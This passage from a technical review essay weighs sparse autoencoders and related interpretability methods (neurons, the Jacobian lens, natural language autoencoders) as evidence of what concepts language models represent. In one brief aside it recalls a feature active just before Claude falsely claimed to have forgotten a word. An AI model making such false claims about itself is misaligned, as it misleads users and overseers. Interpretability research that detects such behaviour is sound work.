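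Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for this advantage in 2025. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on a kind of prompt that was not in the training data. The feature-based classifiers did worse than ordinary linear ones, which worked very well and took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority, although Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

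These results count against using features as detectors when labelled examples are available. They are weaker evidence against the claim that features match concepts. A feature could match the concept of happiness and still perform worse than a classifier built for one collection of tweets, because the classifier can use everything in the activation that helps with those tweets.

### Finding concepts nobody asked for

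A classifier or steering vector requires someone to choose the concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this explains the split between disappointing and encouraging results. Many methods can steer or detect a known concept, but autoencoders are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. Templeton and colleagues didn't know what to look for when they found the inner conflict feature active just before Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten a word.

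Peng and colleagues cite an example from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. The model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had to write a second line that rhymed. Before it began the second line, features for words that rhyme with "it" and for the word "rabbit" were active, and it went on to end the line with "rabbit". The model had apparently planned the rhyme, and interventions on the features confirmed this. The discovery depended on how specific the "rabbit" feature was, because a feature for animals in general would have left it unclear whether the model had planned the rhyme.

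The method can also produce hypotheses about how people behave. Peng and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of news headlines, then labelled the features that best predicted how many readers engaged with a headline. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about surprise get more clicks. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using older text-analysis methods, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

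An unreliable feature does less harm in this kind of work than in detection, where every headline it misses is a mistake. Once a feature has suggested that surprise matters, researchers can mark which headlines express surprise and test the hypothesis without using the feature again.

Peng and colleagues recommend autoencoders for discovering accidental patterns that a predictive model relies on, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could do much the same. The headline study is better evidence that autoencoders are useful for discovery, because it compared the autoencoder with other ways of generating hypotheses. Peng and colleagues don't draw a strict line between discovering concepts and working with known ones, and they think better methods may make features competitive for known concepts.

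## How many concepts get a feature, and whether the divisions are the model's own

A dictionary can have features for concepts that nobody thought to look for and lack features for concepts the model can clearly use. Its size affects both how many concepts it misses and how it divides up the ones it covers.

### Testing coverage

Templeton and colleagues measured coverage using lists of known things. For each item, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. The model labelled these features from examples that activated them, and a person judged whether any label singled out the concept. A label for mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, but one for mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, would just pass.

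Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But in the largest dictionary, the team could find features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model evidently knew about the rest, so the dictionary was incomplete.

The 60% may be somewhat too low, because the test would miss a borough's own feature that ranked sixth on the last token or had too general a label. The figure may also be too high, because the person judged the features' labels and not how the features behaved on other text.

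### How often a concept has to appear

Most concepts that lack a feature in a dictionary are rare. Chemical elements that appeared often in the training text almost always had a feature, while those that hardly appeared did not. To measure this, the team counted how often the names of 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) appeared in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. They chose names with few other meanings, but some false matches remained, such as for "lead".

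The threshold was similar in all four categories. If a concept makes up a fraction p of the tokens and the dictionary has N live features, the concept is more likely than not to have a feature once p is slightly below

1 / N

or anything higher. With about 1.0 million live features, the smallest dictionary has an even chance of including a concept that appears roughly 1,000 times per billion tokens. With 2.7 million the figure is about 370 times, and with 12 million it is about 85. When the team plotted coverage against p × N instead of p, the results for the three dictionaries fell on roughly the same S-shaped curve.

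A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live features, some 85 times as many as the largest dictionary has. If an autoencoder also needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the training data would have to grow 85-fold too. Training compute would then rise roughly 7,000-fold, assuming the share of dead features stayed the same.

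Templeton and colleagues suggest that the rule may come from Zipf's law, which says that the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary of N features covered the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to 1/N. This explanation is speculation, and a dictionary doesn't have exactly one feature for each concept.

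It is also unclear whether the autoencoders' training data or Claude's determines which boroughs get features. The two datasets were very similar, so a borough that was rare in one was rare in the other. Training an autoencoder on a large amount of text about London would help to separate the two explanations. If features for the missing boroughs then appeared, they had been missing because of the autoencoder's data rather than how well Claude had learned the boroughs.

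The rule is also based only on things with one-word names. Researchers can't count cases of inner conflict by searching for a word, so the rule is little help in judging how completely a dictionary covers abstract ideas.

### Why a missing feature is not a missing concept

A dictionary can represent something without having a feature for it. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Many of the boroughs may be represented this way too. Information about them could also be in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

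Even so, a researcher who reads through the features will not come across such a concept, which takes away the method's main advantage.

### One San Francisco or eleven

The smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the next has two, and the largest has eleven. The eleven features point in similar directions, but each represents something more specific than the single feature did. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had seen it in their one-layer model, where a single feature for base64 data split into three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

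Larger dictionaries also add concepts. The two larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contain a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features, while the smallest has nothing similar there.

Splitting follows from the pressure to use few features per token. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) explain this with punctuation in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. A dictionary could reconstruct the activation for a comma from two features, one for punctuation in general and one specific to commas. But if the dictionary has room for separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, each of which can reconstruct its activation alone, only one feature has to be active and the general feature disappears. Its direction remains only as a component of the narrower features, so if the model treats all punctuation alike at some step, no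 single feature shows this.

The number of features for San Francisco thus depends on a number the researcher chose. The labels can all still be right, because a feature for one aspect of the city can be as accurate as one for the whole city. But finding eleven features doesn't show that Claude itself divides San Francisco into eleven units.

### Features with holes in them

A general feature can also remain but miss some of the cases it should cover. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied features for the first letter of a word, because the right answer is easy to check. One feature in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", even though the model could spell "short". Another feature, for the word "short" itself, was active instead.

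This is absorption, and training favours it because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation on "short" contains a + b. Using one feature for each direction gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Since a + b has length √2, a single feature pointing along it can rebuild the same activation with a penalty of about 1.41. The "starts with S" feature must then stay off, or a would be counted twice.

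Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial activations built from four known directions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one occurred only alongside another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the feature for the broader one stopped responding whenever the narrower one was present.

They also checked that the "short" feature in Gemma had taken over representing that the word starts with S. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier had found for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Setting it to zero harmed the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature did. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's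 direction, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds published by other groups. Changing a dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. In dictionaries with few active features, first-letter features tended to be seldom wrong when active but missed many words, while in dictionaries with many active features they tended to miss fewer words but were wrong more often.

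Splitting produces features that are narrower than expected but still easy to describe. Absorption is worse for anyone relying on a label, because the exceptions are arbitrary and the top examples don't include them. Absorption may be one reason Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries. It is hard to say how often it affects less clearly defined concepts, such as deception, because they have no equivalent of a spelling test.

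### Looking for basic units

Bricken and colleagues thought a large enough dictionary might find the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, leaves nothing out and contains only units that cannot be broken down further.

Leask and colleagues test for completeness by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the feature added new information. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and it is now counted twice, so the new feature can only replace old ones. In practice, they sorted most features by whether the smaller dictionary had a close match, which predicted the effect fairly well.

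Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary for GPT-2 small, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. One of these was for the phrase "make sure". When that feature was active, reconstruction error was 22% higher than usual for the smaller dictionary and 13% higher for the larger one. Smaller dictionaries therefore miss some things altogether, rather than just describing them more coarsely.

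Some features in the larger dictionary each resembled several features in the smaller one. This suggests that the larger dictionary had merged some concepts, as in the toy case of French legal text.

To look for such mixtures, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. Instead of activations, this meta-autoencoder had to rebuild 49,152 feature directions from a set of 2,304 more basic ones, using about four at a time. The feature for Albert Einstein came apart roughly as

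d(Einstein) ≈ scientists + famous people + German + astronomy + …

with further parts for electricity and for words beginning with a capital E. The feature for rugby included parts for sport, Ireland and words beginning with R. GPT-4o mini, given only descriptions of the parts, picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

The parts are evidently meaningful, but the meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Another famous German physicist would share most of Einstein's parts, so whatever is specific to Einstein may well be in the unexplained 45%. The result is good evidence that a feature for Einstein has internal structure, but much weaker evidence that the model has no separate representation of him.

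The study covered two small models, and its dictionaries were smaller than Anthropic's. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task.

### Two runs on the same data

Dictionaries of the same size also differ when their autoencoders start training from different random numbers, even when nothing else changes. To measure this difference, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two runs to make the pairs as similar as possible on average. They counted a pair as shared if its two encoder lists had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and its two decoder directions did too.

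Two dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42%. Adding more runs matched more features, but slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in no other run.

The unshared features had lower label scores on average, but some were meaningful. One clear example was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trained only one dictionary could easily have missed it.

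Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Autoencoders trained with the older sparsity penalty, which Templeton and colleagues used, agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. The 30% figure therefore may not hold for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose dictionaries were trained with the older penalty but were far larger.

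In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. They calculated how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it. Many reappeared in nearly every other autoencoder, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

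Labels for the unstable features usually concerned punctuation, capital letters or word fragments, and 39% of them mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for the stable features. The stable group contained more features for phrases, grammatical roles and broad topics. GPT-5 correctly identified which group a feature belonged to from its label alone 88% of the time. Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions considerably more than removing four times as many unstable ones. That ratio was chosen because unstable features are active less often.

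Taken together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so their directions were not random either. This suggests that each run found the same region and divided it differently. Two runs could describe the same ten-dimensional region equally well without sharing a single feature. In a space of n dimensions, an arrow along one axis and an arrow along the main diagonal have a cosine similarity of 1/√n. For ten dimensions that is 0.32, far below the 0.7 needed for a match. But the region in GPT-2 effectively covers about 60% of the available dimensions, so finding it again is a less demanding test than finding a feature again.

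*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that even when a dictionary functions well, its features may not be reproducible. The blog Astral Codex Ten lists disagreement between different dictionaries for the same model among the reasons researchers lost their early optimism about the method in 2024 and 2025.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts may have no correct division into single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2, Mistral and Llama represent the days of the week in a circle, and the months in a similar one. It also found that GPT-2 could not answer questions that could make use of these circles, such as which day is two days from Monday, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

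If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. Along the direction for Monday, Monday has a value of 1 and both Tuesday and Sunday have a value of 0.62, so Tuesday and Sunday can't be told apart by that number alone. An autoencoder can separate the days with seven features, each with a threshold high enough to exclude the neighbouring days. Each feature then covers one part of the circle, but a list of the features doesn't show that the days form a circle.

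To predict where each line will end in text with lines of fixed width, a model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found ten features for this count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, the next from about 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once.

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A straight-line fit to the activations had already predicted the count very accurately, but that accuracy didn't show that the model stores the count along one direction. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks. To check that the model uses the curve, the team replaced the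 six-dimensional part of an activation with the average for a different count, which changed whether the model broke the line.

The ten features and the curve are therefore two descriptions of the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues found the features first and consider them a good starting point. But they also write of a "complexity tax", because the features break one simple quantity into many pieces, each with its own connections. In this case at least, the pieces are fairly consistent, since the same family of features turned up in dictionaries of different sizes, although some of them split according to the width of the line.

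Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that such cases are common. They report curved arrangements for colours, temperatures and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. In principle, an autoencoder can represent a curve compactly, with a small group of features that are all active along its whole length, or tile it with features that each cover a short stretch. They found a mixture of the two, with redundant features that overlap in some places and are too narrow in others.

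This would help explain why runs disagree. A curve has no natural dividing points, so two runs can divide it differently and both be right. The curve would also help explain why steering with a single feature often works poorly, since pushing an activation in a straight line takes it off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues offer these as explanations of earlier results, and the first fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features share a region.

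A smooth curve through a few points can also be misleading. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested whether the positions between two days on the circle of weekdays mean anything. They moved an activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Activations in later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states.

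Time of day did not fill the gaps between days on the circle, even though late Monday is close to Tuesday. Mentioning a time moved the activation by at most about 6 degrees, when neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps either, because it mostly moved activations towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the two days.

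Seven features for the weekdays may be closer to how the model works than a continuous circle is, although they leave out the order of the days. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are themselves separate from one another, so the result may differ for colours.

### What the dictionaries leave unexplained

All of these divisions concern the part of an activation that the autoencoder reconstructs. For Claude 3 Sonnet, up to 35% of the variance is not reconstructed. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the unreconstructed part of activations in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

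They looked for a single table of numbers B that predicts the error e from the activation x,

e ≈ Bx

which would fail if the error were random noise. It worked surprisingly well, predicting about half of the error in typical cases and between 15% and 72% depending on the dictionary. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so the gaps are systematic.

The predictable part shrinks as dictionaries grow, as one would expect if it consists largely of concepts that don't yet have a feature. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size however large the dictionary was, as long as the number of active features per token was the same. Autoencoders trained on the unpredictable part alone did worse and learned less interpretable features. Leaving it out still harmed the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

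If this trend continues, larger dictionaries will recover many of the missing concepts but still leave a remainder. It is uncertain what this remainder is. A more careful method of choosing the active features reduced it only slightly, which suggests that the encoder isn't responsible for most of it. Using information from dictionaries for earlier parts of the model reduced it more.

### Nested dictionaries

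Some of these problems come from the training method and may be fixable. Bussmann and colleagues trained what they call Matryoshka autoencoders, after the Russian nesting dolls. One version for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 features, and its loss adds up the errors of five reconstructions:

L = ‖x − x̂_2,048‖² + ‖x − x̂_6,144‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_65,536‖²

Here x̂_2,048 uses only the first 2,048 features, x̂_6,144 only the first 6,144, and so on. (The full loss has another term to prevent dead features.) Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" is not. The smallest reconstruction must then represent the word "short" without the "short" feature, so the loss is higher if "starts with S" stays off.

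In the first-letter test with 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested autoencoder, down from 0.49 for a comparable ordinary one. The nested version needed one feature per letter on average instead of three. It was also better at removing one concept without disturbing others, and its quality usually held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs often got worse. However, its reconstruction was slightly less accurate, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and it took about 50% longer to train.

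This is a strong reply to the claim that absorption is unavoidable, but it does less to solve the other problems. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee that another run will find the same valuable features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that existing autoencoders, including nested ones, could not faithfully recover an artificial concept tree in which concepts on the same level had overlapping directions. An autoencoder based on matching pursuit recovered it more faithfully. Bussmann and colleagues had recovered a tree almost perfectly, but each concept in their tree had a clearly separate direction.

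### Different scales of the same map

Another reply is that there are many divisions, but this is not a problem. A map of California and a street plan of San Francisco show different things, and neither has the one true set of units. Leask and colleagues take a similar view when they advise choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose also regard a set of features as a useful way of dividing activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

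The map comparison works well for splitting, and also for curves, because a border drawn at 45 characters is no better or worse than one at 50. But it doesn't justify absorption, since a feature for words starting with S that leaves out "short" is wrong at any scale. The comparison also fits less well when two dictionaries are the same size but one has a clear feature for Supreme Court citations and the other has nothing like it, which looks more like an omission than a difference in scale.

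The claim that models represent a wide range of concepts still mostly holds, because it doesn't depend on there being only one way to divide concepts into features. One feature that passes the tests in both English and Chinese is enough to show that Claude 3 Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge similarly in the two languages. That similarity would remain even if another dictionary split the concept of the bridge into three features. The stable features in GPT-2 also tended to be the broader and more meaningful ones, which is encouraging because the evidence for a wide range of concepts depends on such features.

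A specific number of concepts is much harder to defend. Twelve million live features could represent fewer than twelve million concepts, because of splitting and merging, and the model could represent many more concepts that are too rare to have a feature. The known range is also biased towards what people write about most. Templeton and colleagues reported one dictionary of each size, so it is unknown how many of the largest dictionary's features would reappear if they trained it again.

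## What neurons, lenses and written descriptions of activations show

A dictionary comes from a second network, and researchers choose its size and sparsity. If the range of concepts comes from the model rather than from these choices, methods that don't use a dictionary should find it too. Researchers seriously tested three such methods in 2026. One examines single neurons, another lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, and the third trains a language model to describe an activation in sentences.

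### Reading neurons again

Researchers turned to dictionaries largely because neurons seemed uninterpretable. A 2023 OpenAI project started by Nick Cammarata found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, no longer believes neurons are tangled. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

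The poles come from the way current models compute a neuron's activation, which is a product of two readings:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the input to the MLP, g and u are lists of weights specific to the neuron, and SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. If g·x is 4 and u·x is −3, the activation is about −11.8. A neuron's activation can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the neuron may have a different function in each case.

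Cammarata attributes much of what looks like polysemanticity to how neurons change during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things. Weak tools can also make a neuron look polysemantic. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have several other uses, but it was often detecting that the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at earlier text.

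The essay also returns to Inception v1, the image model with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. After some ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several, rather than the additional unrelated mixtures one would expect from superposition. This resembles feature splitting, except that how finely cars are divided depends on the size of the model, not on a researcher's dictionary.

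Cammarata offers all this as a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on what one counts as a single job and how far one looks into weak activations. The companion paper has firmer measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and first asked how many neurons matter at once. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. (A small figure of this kind can still hide a lot, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary.)

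They then sorted each neuron's uses into "modes" according to which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for "tornado".

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be strongly active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time.
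- Removing a neuron harms the model's predictions. Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage that the test could repair.
- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the weakest evidence of the three that the descriptions are accurate, because the comparison was with random text. A judge can tell text about Colorado from random text without knowing whether the neuron is also active on Utah. The third result is stronger evidence, since a badly wrong description would be a poor guide to writing text that strongly activates the neuron. But all three results concern only strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% for each neuron. The labels of dictionary features also fit best at strong activations.

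### What remains of the case for dictionaries

The argument for dictionaries was that unreadable neurons were a sign of superposition, and that superposition made a second network necessary. Goodfire's work challenges the first step. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* had already weakened another part of the argument by reporting that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, so an explanation in terms of neurons need not be longer than one in terms of features.

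Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) still start from the older view that polysemanticity is widespread. In *NeuronScope*, they use several cooperating language-model agents to describe the different concepts a single neuron responds to. Their paper came out in January, so it isn't a reply to Goodfire. The two views are closer than they look, because Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They judge a neuron by its function in the network, so two kinds of text that look unrelated to a reader can count as one function if the model uses them in the same way.

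A good defense of dictionaries is that readable neurons wouldn't make the residual stream readable. An MLP usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, and a large model has dozens of MLPs, all writing to the same stream. Each neuron writes along its own direction, and there are too many directions for all of them to be perpendicular. The residual stream, which the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries covered, could therefore have superposition even if every neuron represented exactly one concept.

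I think this reply saves superposition better than it saves autoencoders.

If neurons are readable, their output directions already form a dictionary, and researchers don't have to choose its size. But the 2024 comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet still favours features over neurons. A fair test today would have the same agents describe neurons and features from one model, then score both sets of descriptions on the same text.

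The dispute doesn't much affect the range of concepts found. Neurons for Colorado, the Titanic and "do it yourself" are as specific as many dictionary features, and both camps find that the model represents such concepts, though they disagree about where to look for them.

### Words the model is disposed to say

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, starts from the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked how a small change to an activation would change what the model says, now or later in the text. For a single prompt, calculus gives the answer as a table of numbers called a Jacobian. They averaged this table over about a thousand prompts:

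J = average of (change in the final layer at this or a later token) / (change in the activation at this token)

There is one such table for each layer. To read an activation h, they compute

scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the model's own table for turning its final layer into a score for each token, norm is its usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates, which works badly in earlier layers.

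The averaging removes what is specific to one prompt, so the list contains words the activation tends to make the model output across many contexts, even if the model isn't about to output them here. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, "spider" appears in the middle layers when the model processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

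To test whether the model uses such a word, Gurnee and colleagues swap it for another. Each word has a direction in each layer. Suppose the directions for "spider" and "ant" have length 1 and are at right angles, and the activation reaches 5 along the first and 0.5 along the second. The swap exchanges the two numbers and leaves the rest alone:

h′ = h − 4.5 v(spider) + 4.5 v(ant)

After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

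Swapping France for China tests whether many computations use the same representation, which clamping a feature on one prompt cannot test. The researchers made the same swap in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. Across four countries and four kinds of question, 42 of 48 swaps worked. Swaps worked less often for months, rarely for animals, and in none of the 48 trials with number words. Overall, 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength.

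Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the lens's directions for number words. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The results for countries are therefore better than is typical.

About 25 lens words are meaningfully active at a time, and together they explain at most 10% of an activation's variance, but they affect the model's answers more than that share suggests. For questions with an unspoken intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for that step without using the lens, then split it into a part made of lens words and a remainder. The lens-word part typically held 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, yet swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so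 in 28%, which fell to 6% when they also held the relevant lens words fixed.

A comparison with a dictionary of features helps explain what is in the rest. At most about 15% of the dictionary's features, excluding those that simply produce the next token, pointed mainly towards a few lens words. One feature in this group was labelled "numeric constraints and ranges", and its top words were forms of "limit" in several languages. Many features outside the lens concerned minor textual details, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. A long list of dictionary features therefore mixes concepts the model could readily put into words with many such details.

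The lens can name concepts only with single tokens from the model's vocabulary, so "blackmail" appears only as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that covers about 12,700 common words by averaging the model's activations just before each word would occur. With it, they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But someone still has to choose the words in advance. The lens also produces noise in roughly the first third of the layers, perhaps because nothing there is ready to put into words or because the method fails that far from the output.

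The paper claims more broadly that these representations work like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the human brain, a shared store that many processes can read. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, concludes that the lens has found something significant whether or not that analogy holds. The review also warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after the fact.

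### Writing Spanish and knowing that it is Spanish

Another swap shows why finding a concept in a model doesn't establish how the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and exchanged the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". Claude then identified the language as French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its answer for the old currency changed from the peseta to the franc.

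However, when asked to continue the passage, the model kept writing fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. Hugging Face's *J-Space* interprets this as the model using at least two routes for the same fact, one for automatic language processing and another for report and flexible reasoning.

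In the dictionary study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, replacing early features that track the language had changed the language of the answer. The results are compatible if the two methods found different representations of the same language. But they make the label "Spanish" ambiguous, because it fits both a direction that controls which words the model produces and one that controls what the model says about those words.

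Character counts can also be missing from the lens while a model is using them. Dictionary features had revealed how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue text with lines of fixed width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When it was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

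### Descriptions in sentences

A ranked list of words can't express how the words relate to each other. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May 2026, replace the list with a few short paragraphs. They consist of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a token and writes a description. The reconstructor sees only the description and has to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

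L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V(h) is the description and R turns it back into an activation. As in a sparse autoencoder, the information has to pass through a bottleneck, but the bottleneck is text.

This loss doesn't require the text to make sense, and in some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. For these summaries, they asked Claude to imagine what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about", so the descriptions begin as one model's guesses about another. With this initial training alone, the models explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised the figure to between 60% and 80%.

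Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction. These changes should have ruined it if the two models had developed a private code, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five evaluations in which they already knew something the activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they tested, though sometimes only slightly, as when Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification task. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five evaluations, so the results show that training helps, but not that the method is needed for such tasks.

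Interventions are more informative. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description of its activation to mention a mouse. They rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and added the difference to the original activation. When the added difference was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model then gave more odd numbers, even though the edit contained no numbers.

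The main weakness of the written descriptions is that they often contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular source that the text never mentions. The rate of such false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim that recurred at several nearby tokens was more likely to be true. Removing a true claim tended to hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but not consistently enough to check individual claims this way.

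These checks cover only claims about the text, because there is no known answer against which to check a claim about what the model is doing with it. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* takes the cautious position that even an implausible description, such as one about dogs when the text is a recipe, can't strictly be ruled out as an account of the computation. The verbaliser might also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. A sparse autoencoder is less able to do this, because its encoder only multiplies, adds and applies a threshold.

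### How the methods compare with dictionaries

The lens supports what dictionaries had found about languages. When Sonnet 4.5 reads a Chinese question about the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" appear in the middle layers. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" makes the model answer with the Chinese word for "long". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense thinks in English there. The lens is poorly suited to testing this, because it can show a concept only as a token, and a direction shared by all languages would still appear as a word in one of them. The swap is good evidence that the languages share a representation, but weaker evidence that this representation is English.

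Single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had shown a similar separation of meaning from language. There is a count of how many features respond to both a paragraph and its translation, but there seems to be none for neurons.

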